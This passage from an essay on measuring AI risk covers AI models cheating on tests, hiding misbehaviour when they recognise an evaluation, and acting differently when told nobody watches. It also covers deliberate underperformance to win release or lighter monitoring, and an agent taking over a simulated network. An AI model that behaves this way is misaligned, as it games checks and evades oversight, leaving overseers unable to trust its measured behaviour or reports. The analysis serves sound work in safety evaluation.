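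Evidence also suggests that training can change real behaviour. After failures during internal use, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the cheating rates that AISI measured ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, including alignment training. A lower precursor rate after training is therefore some evidence of lower risk, and the evidence is stronger if the rate also falls on a measurement that the developer did not train on.

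### What developers log, fix and publish

A developer can count only the use it can examine. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The resulting rates may be accurate for ordinary chats but of little use to the payment company in assessing an agent that repairs databases.

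Safeguards also limit what a developer can learn. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers cannot see what the model would have done without it. If the payment company automatically ends any run in which the agent opens a forbidden folder, its logs will no longer show how often the agent goes on to steal a password. The block would reduce thefts, but the company would lose the data it needs to predict what happens if the block fails.

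Choosing between versions creates another error. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. Suppose a company trains ten equally safe versions of an agent, each of which would average 20 flags in a test. By chance, the version with the fewest flags will typically have about 13. If the company releases that version and publishes its score, it will seem to have cut the precursor rate by a third. Testing the chosen version again on fresh tasks would remove the error.

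Developers also choose which incidents to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI described six incidents in a post about its new framework for "misalignment reports", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. OpenAI said it had been publishing less often than it wanted to and the framework would speed this up. The six cases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they cannot be the numerator of a rate because OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that month.

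A penalty for each reported event would make the counts less reliable. Suppose developer A has 50 precursors, finds 90% of them and reports 45, while developer B has 100, finds 20% and reports 20. B looks safer than A because it searches less. If a regulator fines developers for every report, A can save money by searching less too. If A's detection rate drops to 30%, it will report 15 precursors, and the regulator will see a two-thirds drop even though A still has 50.

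US aviation tries to remove this incentive. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to the confidential scheme mentioned earlier generally avoid a fine or suspension. An AI regulator could similarly punish a failure to report an event more heavily than the event itself, but someone other than the developer would have to find the unreported events. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. An outside examiner can check a developer's detection rate only if it has access to the raw logs.

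### More realistic tests

If a concealing model cannot tell a test from ordinary use, it will misbehave in both, so a more realistic test lowers q. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Williams and colleagues improved the simulated tools in agent tests by giving the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. When a GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, so it did no better than guessing.

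This approach assumes that the model under test is no better than the judge at spotting a simulation. OpenAI expects that assumption to fail over time, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. To track this, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models recognise a particular test.

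Realistic details may also not be enough to keep a model from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A test that leaves an administrator's password within an agent's reach is unusual by design, however realistic the simulated server is.

### Measurements from ordinary use

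Williams and colleagues avoid most artificial cues by starting from real conversations. They take a conversation with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

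The forecasts of the rates themselves were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

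The method assumes that future users will resemble past ones, and that the new model's first reply shows enough about how it would behave in a longer conversation. It also works only for events common enough to appear in the sample. At a rate of 1 in a million, the rate of the payment company's delete commands, there is only about a 26% chance that 300,000 conversations contain even one such event.

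Monitoring a model after release measures its behavior in real use instead of a simulation, but the model may still act differently because it is being observed. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Their rates of rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between when they were told that someone might monitor their answers and when they were told that nobody would. A precursor rate measured in monitored use may therefore not apply where a model has reason to infer that nobody is watching.

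### Evidence from model internals

Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activations that it recognizes a test, rather than relying on its statements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did this for six models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best probe for each model scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

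Suppose the payment company had a probe for concealment that flagged 70% of concealing models and 30% of safe ones. If the probe did not flag its model, the probability of concealment would fall from 10% to about 4.5%, similar to the effect of a passed test when q is 50%. This calculation assumes that the probe detects concealment itself. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that existing probes for evaluation awareness respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. A probe with this flaw would flag a multiple-choice exam whether or not the model recognised it as a test.

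Steering requires fewer assumptions about what the activations mean, because researchers can see whether the model's behaviour changes. But the pattern they steer with must control awareness and little else. If steering also made the model worse at following instructions, an increase in misbehaviour would not show that the model had been hiding anything.

### Upper bounds from capability

If a model cannot carry out an attack even when it tries, it does not matter whether it conceals. An analyst who does not trust the measured precursor rate can take the attempt as the precursor and assume that every run contains one, which sets a to 1 in the earlier upper bound:

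P(C) ≤ c_max + u_max

To limit c_max, the payment company could order its agent to destroy a copy of the records and count how often it succeeds. If 300 independent attempts all fail, c_max is about 1 in 100. This limit is far weaker than the 3 in 10 million from the clean record, but that figure holds only if the agent keeps behaving as it has. Lowering c_max to 1 in 10 million in the same way would take 30 million failed attempts.

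The bound also assumes that the agent tried its best. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as Business Standard describes it, raises the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. It might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The second row of the o3 table gives a small-scale example. In a scenario that tests for this behavior, the released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples. Testers can make underperformance less likely by training the model on the task or giving it expert help, but they also have to allow for better tools it might get after release.

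Models no longer fail at some kinds of attack. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in every run it completed, so the payment company can't get a useful bound on the risk of similar attacks by counting on the model to fail. It would have to get the bound from the barriers instead, by checking that the backups survive even when an attacker controls the administrator's account.
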